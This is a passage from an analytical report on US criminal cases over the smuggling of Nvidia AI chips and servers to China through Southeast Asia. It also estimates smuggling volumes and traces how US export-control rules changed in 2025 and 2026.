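The way the sales were set up could also have helped Earthmade avoid scrutiny. In Georgia, English openly asked the server maker to supply Thai companies, so the review covered who those companies were. If Earthmade bought the servers in its own name and exported them itself, its suppliers had less reason to investigate anyone in Malaysia. The suppliers did ask about destinations, however, or there would have been no need for false papers. The Department of Justice quotes Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, as saying that Lui allegedly used "false paperwork and shipments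 through third countries".

The fuller accounts of the indictment refer to three unnamed US manufacturers. Buying from several companies could have kept each one from seeing the total size of Earthmade's purchases. Earthmade could equally have bought from several because H100 servers were scarce, since many honest buyers took whatever stock they could find.

Earthmade's website is weak evidence of who the three were. Kovar looked at its mix of Supermicro, Dell and Nvidia products in October 2026, more than two years after the last publicly described order. A reseller can also list a brand it buys through a distributor without dealing with the manufacturer.

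### Whether the manufacturers were deceived

Prosecutors' description of the documents gives the manufacturers a defense. If Lui and others lied about the end users, the manufacturers were victims of the scheme, and BIS's guidance did not require them to investigate a customer's statements without a reason. When the Department of Justice announced the arrest, an FBI official thanked unnamed partners in the private sector, so some companies evidently helped the investigation.

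Some buyers also tried to fool sellers who did check. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* cites a person close to Supermicro as saying that some customers facing inspections by the company copied the serial numbers of its servers and attached them to other machines. A compliance officer in California would have had trouble detecting this without examining the hardware.

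Critics of the industry argue that the warning signs were plain. The most striking example in the Lui case is the Malaysian lumber and plywood company, which closely resembles the bakery in BIS's example. But the manufacturers could react only if they knew about the company, and its name need not have appeared in their records, because it allegedly paid Earthmade, which then paid the manufacturers. The public accounts do not identify the end users named in the false documents. If the lumber company was one of them, a quick internet search should have raised questions, but if the documents named a plausible data center operator, the manufacturers had much less reason to be suspicious.

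Earthmade is a better test, since its suppliers knew who was buying. According to the fuller accounts, it was about two months old when it placed the January order and about five months old when it ordered 512 servers in April. California's business register is public, and a manufacturer would normally look into a new company's finances before accepting an order of that size. Payment in advance might have satisfied the credit department, but it would still have been reasonable to ask where the money came from. The April order should have prompted at least a call to the supposed end user, roughly the check that the Thai company failed in February, even though a young company can be legitimate and many new firms were buying GPUs in 2024.

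Greed doesn't fully explain why a manufacturer might not have made that call. H100s were so scarce that a company that turned away a doubtful buyer could probably have sold the same servers to someone else. A salesperson on commission would have had more reason to keep the doubtful buyer, because the replacement might have been a colleague's customer.

According to the fuller accounts, a sales manager at one of the manufacturers is an unindicted co-conspirator, meaning someone who prosecutors say took part in the scheme but whom this indictment does not charge. Prosecutors may leave such a person out because the evidence is weak, the person is cooperating, or they plan to bring charges later. The accusation is untested, and the manager cannot contest it at Lui's trial as a defendant could.

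If the allegation is true, that manufacturer would find it harder to say that Earthmade deceived it. BIS warns in its guidance that a company can be liable for what an employee knows, and US prosecutors can generally charge a company for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. The manufacturer could respond that the manager hid the truth from its compliance staff. That might well persuade prosecutors not to charge the company, but it is not a complete legal defense. The allegation would not affect the other two manufacturers.

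A larger case from March 2026 also suggests that false papers are weak evidence of an innocent seller. The US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants, who include a co-founder of Supermicro, worked with executives at a buyer to falsify records showing the buyer as the end user. Supermicro said the alleged conduct violated its policies and controls. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, calculated that one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the buyer, an alleged front company. With a customer that large, people beyond those handling the account probably had reason to wonder where the servers were going. None of this identifies Earthmade's suppliers or shows what they knew.

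Nvidia pointed to the failed Georgia orders as evidence that its "due diligence process works well". The process worked on those orders, but blocked sales don't show how many others got through. Senator Elizabeth Warren drew the opposite conclusion from the Supermicro charges. According to Lucas, she said that she and Senator Jim Banks wanted to freeze Nvidia's export licenses until the company took national security seriously. A freeze would not have affected the sales alleged in the Lui case, because servers bound for Malaysia needed no license.

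## Earlier American prosecutions and their outcomes, 2025 and 2026

The servers in the Georgia case never left the United States. In four other American cases from 2025 and 2026, prosecutors say that chips or servers reached China, and in three of them at least one defendant has pleaded guilty. These four cases are the best available guide to what a conviction could mean for Lui, although few sentences are public. Defendants who have not pleaded guilty are presumed innocent.

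### ALX Solutions, August 2025

In August 2025 the authorities arrested two Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a license from October 2022 to July 2025. Their company, ALX Solutions, started shortly after the first chip controls and operated from El Monte, a short drive from Earthmade's address in City of Industry. The same US Attorney's office brought both cases.

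The complaint quotes a description of the chip as the "most powerful GPU chip on the market", which would fit the H100 for much of that period. Export and business records indicated at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Such companies, like Earthmade's alleged customers, are unlikely to be the end users.

Companies in Hong Kong and China paid ALX, including one Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. None of the companies that supposedly received the goods had paid it. This mismatch is useful evidence because prosecutors can usually get both the export filings and the American bank records without help from a foreign government. Agents also searched the ALX office and seized the defendants' phones, where they reported finding messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade the export laws.

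A judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reported that on June 12, 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China. This was probably one of the ALX defendants, since both are Chinese nationals and the same US Attorney's office announced the sentence.

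### The Florida real estate company, November 2025

Prosecutors say Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their Tampa company, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy Nvidia GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company was never involved in a real estate transaction. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names two other defendants, Jing Chen, who was in the United States on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied GPUs.

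Ho, Chen and Li allegedly looked for customers in China before placing orders through Janford and another American company, as Fortune (2025) reported from the indictment. If prosecutors can prove that sequence, the defendants could hardly argue that an overseas customer diverted the chips without their knowledge.

The indictment describes four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with more memory.

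The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. If all of it paid for the 400 A100s, each cost about $9,700, a plausible price for a chip that was by then more than four years old. By the measure in BIS's rules, 400 A100s have about the same processing performance as 126 H100s, or 16 eight-GPU servers, which is less than Earthmade's January 2024 order alone.

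Ho faces 18 counts, Raymond 12, and Li and Chen four each. All four face charges of conspiring to violate ECRA, smuggling and conspiring to launder money, the same three types of charge that Lui faces.

On December 8, 2026, Axelbank (2026) reported in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* that a Tampa man who used a fake real estate office had pleaded guilty to export violations. The man could be either Ho or Chen, who both lived in Tampa when agents arrested them. The description fits Ho somewhat better because he co-owned Janford.

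### Operation Gatekeeper in Texas, December 2025

Federal prosecutors in Houston announced a much larger case, Operation Gatekeeper, on December 8, 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

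Hsu bought thousands of the chips from Lenovo, The Wire China reported. The court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Hsu then falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Dennis (2026) reported in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that the labels included "adapter modules". The network's routes ran through Singapore, Malaysia and Canada, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025).

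Nicholas Ganjei, the chief federal prosecutor in Houston, described Hao Global as a shell company with almost no assets, according to KEDT (2025), a South Texas public broadcaster. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China, some of it from a logistics company in Hong Kong, helped fund the purchases. That is about a third of the $160 million, and the public accounts do not give the source of the rest. Some of the attempted exports may never have been paid for.

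Investigators separately seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. That figure is the value of what the government took, not the amount of money that came in from China.

Two other men face charges in the same operation. Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, allegedly had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels on GPUs with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabeled GPUs, agreed that the inspectors would not say the goods were going to China, and discussed what false story might persuade the authorities to release a detained shipment.

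Both have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China. Hsu agreed to cooperate with prosecutors, which could shorten his sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026, but there appears to be no public report of the outcome.

### The New York case: $2.5 billion bought, $510 million allegedly diverted

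In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". The servers in the case contained Nvidia's H200 data-center chips and its next-generation B200s.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company, identified as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

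Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they do not give a figure for the whole period. On their account, the full amount diverted is therefore between $510 million and $2.5 billion. Some press reports, including China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), give $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted goods.

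*Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) describes messages from the indictment that may explain the rush. In January 2025, the US government announced that new export restrictions would begin on May 13. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" In March, the executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling chips and expressed concern. Liaw tried to reassure the executive and kept asking about orders.

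The messages alone leave room for a defense, because a salesperson with a lawful customer would also want to deliver before a rule changed and might also reassure a nervous buyer. The inspection evidence is harder to explain innocently, although its most vivid parts concern Sun rather than Liaw.

### The dummy servers

The New York defendants allegedly used the serial-number trick that TweakTown described, on a large scale. They set up "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in Supermicro's boxes, with the labels and serial numbers that inspectors expected to find, when the real machines were already in China. Inspectors could probably have discovered the deception by switching on a few of the dummies.

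Supermicro's compliance staff began a first audit of Company-1 in late 2024, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor to carry it out. Supermicro planned a stricter audit for August 2025. Sun estimated that preparing for it would take about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus from the hotel. According to the indictment, the compliance employee was off-site during the audit, at entertainment that Company-1 paid for.

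Sun afterwards told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days. Prosecutors will presumably argue that Liaw was celebrating a successful deception. His lawyers could answer that an executive would be just as pleased that an honest customer had passed. Not all of the 2,107 units were necessarily fake, since the Justice Department refers to thousands of dummies overall, while Gerut says hundreds were staged for the August audit.

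BIS sent its own inspector in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing dummies the day before the visit, using a hair dryer to loosen the labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as "Michael", someone from the buyer's law firm, and answered the officer's questions.

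### What happened to the November trial

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty at first, and Judge Edgardo Ramos set the trial for November 2, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. Liaw was released on a $5 million bond. Chang has never appeared in court and apparently remains in Taiwan.

On October 8, less than four weeks before the trial date, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The first three matched the charges from March, and the obstruction count was new. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes.

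The trial did not begin in November. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, wrote that the court had moved it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce material relevant to the defense. This explanation comes from a small business site and has little other support. By December 1, EconoTimes gave May 3, 2027 as Liaw's next court date. The court may have postponed the trial again, or the May date may be for something else.

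On December 8, prosecutors announced a superseding indictment that added a third current defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The schedule could change again, because a new defendant's lawyers normally need months to read the evidence.

Supermicro itself is not a defendant. It said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators.

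### The sentences so far

At least three people and one company have pleaded guilty in these cases: Hsu, Hao Global, Sun and the Tampa man. No jury verdict appears to have been publicly reported in any of the four cases. Prosecutors have therefore not yet had to persuade a jury that a defendant knew where the chips were going. The defendant's knowledge is likely to be the central dispute in the Lui case if it goes to trial.

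The California sentence of June 2026 is the only prison term that has been clearly reported. It was for one year and one day, a common length in federal cases because only prisoners serving more than a year can earn time off for good behavior, up to 54 days a year. With full credit, the defendant would serve a little over ten months.

If the defendant sentenced in June was an ALX defendant, the court imposed a short term in a case involving tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips and a statutory maximum of 20 years. Lui may well face a longer sentence if convicted, because the servers are worth several times more, prosecutors also allege money laundering, and defendants convicted by a jury usually receive longer sentences than those who plead guilty. The June sentence still suggests that judges will not automatically impose terms near the maximum.

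Hsu's sentence would be a better comparison because the case involved $160 million, although any reduction for cooperation would make it less useful. The judge will sentence Sun on September 8, 2027, eleven months after the plea. Courts often delay sentencing when a defendant may testify, so that the sentence can reflect how helpful the testimony was.

The nearest precedent for companies is a 2006 case with small penalties. Gerut found that Supermicro pleaded guilty that year to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It paid a $150,000 criminal fine and about $305,000 in civil penalties to two agencies. Hao Global could be fined much more, up to twice the gross gain from its offense, but as a shell company it may have no money left to pay.

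At least one ruling has gone against the government. EconoTimes reviewed five chip cases and counted one decision that excluded key evidence, but did not identify the case. It also referred to "judgments" in the plural, so other defendants may have been sentenced with little attention.

### How the Lui case compares

| Case | Goods | Alleged route | Money | Main evidence | Status in December 2026 |
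|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Payments from Hong Kong and China, including one of $1 million | Export and bank records, phone messages | Probably one sentence of a year and a day |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported; H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million from China | Intercepted goods, wire transfers | One Tampa defendant has pleaded guilty |
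| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | Singapore, Malaysia and Canada | More than $50 million from China | Seized goods, false labels, wire transfers | Hsu and Hao Global have pleaded guilty; two others deny the charges |
| Supermicro employees and broker, New York | At least $510 million of servers, out of $2.5 billion bought | Taiwan and another part of Southeast Asia | Company-1 bought the servers | Messages, surveillance video | Sun has pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang is at large |
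| Earthmade, California | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | $176 million from two Malaysian companies | Orders, packing list, email to a Malaysian official | Indicted September 29, 2026, and arrested October 1 |

Dennis counted 11 defendants and about $974 million in diverted chips and servers across four of these cases, leaving out ALX. The total is only a rough guide to scale because it combines the value of goods in three cases with wire transfers in the fourth, and the Texas figure includes chips that were never exported.

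All five cases involve Southeast Asia, which is unsurprising because the rules let sellers ship to much of the region without a license. The companies are less alike than they first appear. ALX and Earthmade were both new, apparently formed within weeks or months of a major chip rule. Janford's main peculiarity was that its name didn't suit its business, and Hao Global's was its lack of assets. Supermicro, founded in 1993, was a large manufacturer with a compliance department. A seller who checked only incorporation dates would have found nothing suspicious in a case like the one in New York.

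In the ALX case, the payments came from companies other than the declared recipients, and in the Florida and Texas cases they came directly from China. Earthmade's money allegedly came from its two Malaysian customers, so the payments appeared to fit a sale to Malaysia. In the New York case, Company-1 likewise appeared as the buyer. The Lui and New York cases, the two largest alleged schemes, had more ordinary-looking payments than the others, perhaps because manufacturers examine large orders more carefully. Prosecutors in the Lui case may therefore have to rely more on documents, messages and witnesses to connect the servers to China.

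The cases also differ in whom the sellers needed to deceive. Hsu bought chips inside the United States, where Lenovo needed no export license to sell them. The alleged New York scheme involved people inside the manufacturer. The Lui case may fall between the two, if the fuller accounts are right that prosecutors consider a manufacturer's sales manager a co-conspirator.

### From shipment to charges

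| Case | Alleged exports or orders | First arrest or charge | Months after the first | Months after the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | 34 | 1 |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 to January 2025 | November 2025 | 13 | 10 |
| Hsu and Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | May 2025 | 7 | Less than 1 |
| New York, the $510 million only | April to May 2025 | March 2026 | 11 | 10 |
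| Earthmade | January to July 2024 | September 2026 | 32 | 26 |

The dates are approximate. The Florida row covers only completed exports, and the Earthmade row uses the dates of the three orders described publicly. The New York scheme as a whole allegedly began around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges.

Lui's case stands out for the long gap between the last known order and his arrest. Hsu was arrested in the same month that the alleged exports ended, and the government then kept the case largely under seal for about seven months. In Florida, agents stopped two exports before they were complete. Intervening early lets prosecutors show a jury the actual chips and keeps at least some of them from reaching China. There is no public sign of a seizure in the Lui case, and any server that reached China in March 2024 had been there for two and a half years when he was arrested.

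The Georgia case took almost as long, with about 23 months between the last order and the charges, even though BIS had received a tip in early 2024. Investigators in the Lui case may have started late, or they may have needed foreign records, since the customers and the official who received the March 2024 email were all in Malaysia. Requests for evidence from another government can take a year or more. Investigators may also have spent the time persuading someone involved to cooperate, but nothing public confirms this.

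## How much was smuggled, and how the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who estimated the size of the smuggling trade in 2025 and early 2026 did not know about Earthmade, and other schemes presumably remain undiscovered. Every estimate of the total therefore has to combine the known cases with a guess about the rest.

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000.

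The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of results. They modeled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy in bulk from server makers or chip makers, and send part of what they buy to China. Where they could, the researchers based the number of such companies and the size of their orders on known cases.

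The few known cases came mostly from press reports, some based on interviews with sellers who had reason to exaggerate. As a rough check, the CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That is close to the median, but several sellers may have advertised the same chips, and CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

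If the median is about right, smuggled chips made up around 10 percent of the AI training computing power China acquired in 2024. The range for that share is 1 to 40 percent.

### Epoch AI's estimate through 2025

The newest full estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It puts the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a newer B200 counts as a little more than two. The central figure would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

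Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. The first, a supply-side estimate, began with a list of alleged diversions taken from indictments and investigative reporting. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divided it by the share of smuggling they thought had been detected. For example, if 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 25 percent would imply a total of 600,000, a rate of 10 percent would imply 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent would imply fewer than 190,000.

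The second starts from the sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells, as CNAS had. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would come to 120,000. Epoch AI then scaled up the result because it thought some buyers, perhaps a fifth, arranged their own smuggling without a vendor.

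The supply-side estimate had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the vendor-side estimate had a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two, giving more weight to the supply-side estimate.

The main weakness of the estimate is its assumed detection rate. Epoch AI used a median of about 25 percent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate. Two entries also dominate the list of cases. The New York case against Supermicro employees and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed's data centers reportedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported, but the missing chips may not be in China.

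In a third estimate, Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. An error in that model could affect all three.

Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap if traders hid the destination from Malaysian customs but declared the goods to Chinese customs, which they had no reason to deceive because selling these chips is legal inside China. That sum would buy about 90,000 GPUs at the price in Earthmade's January 2024 order. But the two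 countries' records may differ for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, for instance, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's records as an export to Hong Kong.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. One is direct purchase by universities and research institutes.

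### The Lui case as a share of the total

If the Lui case involved about 8,500 GPUs, the rough figure for $300 million worth of H100 servers, it would be a noticeable but small part of the total for 2024:

| Estimate for 2024 | Central figure | 90 percent range | Lui case as a share of the central figure | Share across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | 6 percent | 1 to 43 percent |
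| Epoch AI | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 | 5 percent | 2 to 13 percent |

These shares are probably a little too high, because prosecutors say the scheme began in 2023. They are also based on the full $300 million. The 119 servers with a publicly described path out of the United States would hold about 950 GPUs, or 0.7 percent of the CNAS median.

The allegations also suggest that CNAS's lowest estimate for 2024, 10,000 chips, is too low. The chips allegedly smuggled in the Lui case would account for almost all of it, and CNAS also cites a reported order of 2,400 H100s for a single Chinese customer. If both allegations are true and the chips reached China, the total must have been higher.

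Epoch AI's list, published in April 2026, does not include Earthmade. The case would have ranked fourth by number of chips. Some of the same servers may appear in the list under another name, since reporters identified several brokers only by a first name. If they don't, the press missed a scheme of this size for about two years. That fits the assumption that most smuggling stays hidden, though one case is not enough to estimate the share that does.

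### The worldwide licensing plan of January 2025

Shortly before President Biden left office, BIS issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as "a tiered, worldwide licensing framework" with new controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of some AI models.

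Eighteen close allies would have kept nearly unrestricted access to chips. Exports to China and other countries under arms embargoes would have remained blocked. Malaysia and Singapore were in the large group between them. BIS planned to limit each country in that group to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data center companies.

Exporters had until mid-May 2025 to comply. Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder charged in New York, allegedly asked a customer to speed up its orders to beat a deadline, probably this one.

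The rule never took effect in practice. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule and not enforce it. The replacement took another 18 months. Until then, the old text stayed in the regulations, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including subsidiaries in other countries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that administration officials disagreed about whether the earlier rules had left a gap. BIS had introduced a headquarters test in 2023, so the 2026 statement at least partly restated an existing rule.

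The rules on sales to China itself also changed in 2025. In April, the U.S. government began requiring licenses for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It relented in July, but China discouraged its own companies from buying the chip. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in the three months between April and July.

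### Whether an H100 can now go to China legally

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. A BIS rule carrying out the decision took effect on January 15, 2026.

The rule did not remove the license requirement. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review certain applications, from a presumption of denial to a decision in each case. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The manufacturers' specifications give these results:

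| GPU | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Review of a direct sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

BIS could therefore license H100s for China today. It gives the H200 as its example, but the policy also covers "less advanced chips" that were on sale in the United States when the rule was published. There appears to be no public report of a license for H100s, and a Chinese buyer would normally prefer the H200 because it has more memory.

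Under these terms, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. The combined processing performance of the chips sent to China may be no more than half that of the same product shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, on US soil.

Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips may not go to military or intelligence users or to organizations on the Entity List, and those users may not access them over the internet. The Chinese recipient must describe its physical security and how it screens customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users in China and several other countries. BIS still reviews applications without these certifications under the presumption of denial.

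The policy covers only exports from the United States. The law firm Covington says in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that re-exports, and transfers within China, still face a presumption of denial. A trader in Kuala Lumpur who applied to send H100s to Shenzhen should still expect a refusal, while a company in California applying to send them there directly would have some hope of approval.

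### New licenses for Malaysia and Singapore

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of the regulatory gap that the alleged Lui route used. The rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because of the risk of diversion, and the government can add others. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

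| Period | H100s sold directly to China | H100s sold to a Malaysian-owned company for use in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to mid-May 2025 | License, presumption of denial | No license |
| Mid-May 2025 to January 14, 2026 | License, presumption of denial | License on paper, not enforced |
| January 15 to November 18, 2026 | License, case by case if the conditions are met | License on paper, not enforced |
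| From November 19, 2026 | License, case by case if the conditions are met | License |

Companies with headquarters in the United States, or with an American parent, do not need the new license for their operations in the five countries, although the exporter must report the shipments. A smuggler might therefore name an American-owned company in Malaysia as the recipient, and the seller would again have to work out whether the company really planned to use the machines. Smugglers could also move to a country not on the list.

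The other main part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that rent chips abroad rather than buying them. A seller now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which works out as follows for H100s:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers**

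The 512 servers allegedly ordered in April 2024 would have been more than five times that. The estimates by CNAS and Epoch AI leave out renting, which had been a legal alternative to smuggling for many Chinese companies. By restricting renting, BIS may have made smuggled chips more attractive, at least until enforcement improves.

The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still amend it. BIS apparently did not draft the rule, which its announcement describes as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

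### Licensed sales and the case for punishing smugglers

The January policy makes it harder to explain why smuggling H100s is so serious. Prosecutors and the FBI describe the alleged shipments as a threat to national security, but the government is now willing to let Chinese companies buy a better chip if they meet its conditions and it receives a share of the price. One could argue that the main difference between a smuggler and a licensed exporter is therefore the paperwork and the fee, and that long prison sentences are excessive.

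The amounts involved strengthen that argument. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. CNAS estimated about 900,000, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both figures exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled through 2025, even counting each H200 as only one H100, and both are more than 100 times the rough total for the Lui case.

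IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H100 and H200 generation, so these products are not obsolete. Opponents of the sales take this as a reason to stop them. It is equally a reason to take smuggling seriously, so they can consistently want both fewer licenses and tougher prosecutions.

Supporters of licensing answer that the conditions attached to a sale matter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in a BIS press release that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology. With a license, the government can refuse a military buyer, limit the quantity and find out who will use the chips, none of which it can do when chips are smuggled. The Chinese government, which an FBI official named as Lui's alleged customer, would be unlikely to get a license.

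This seems the better argument in principle. Governments license many dangerous goods, including explosives and medicines, and people who sell them illegally don't usually get much sympathy just because others sell them legally. But the argument depends on officials using their power to choose. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS also has few ways to check inside China whether a buyer keeps its promises. If a licensed buyer can quietly give a military laboratory access, the government has less control than the conditions suggest.

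Legal sales might also reduce smuggling by giving buyers another source. There is a little evidence for this, since demand for black-market chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20. But the January policy does not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which Epoch AI believes made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

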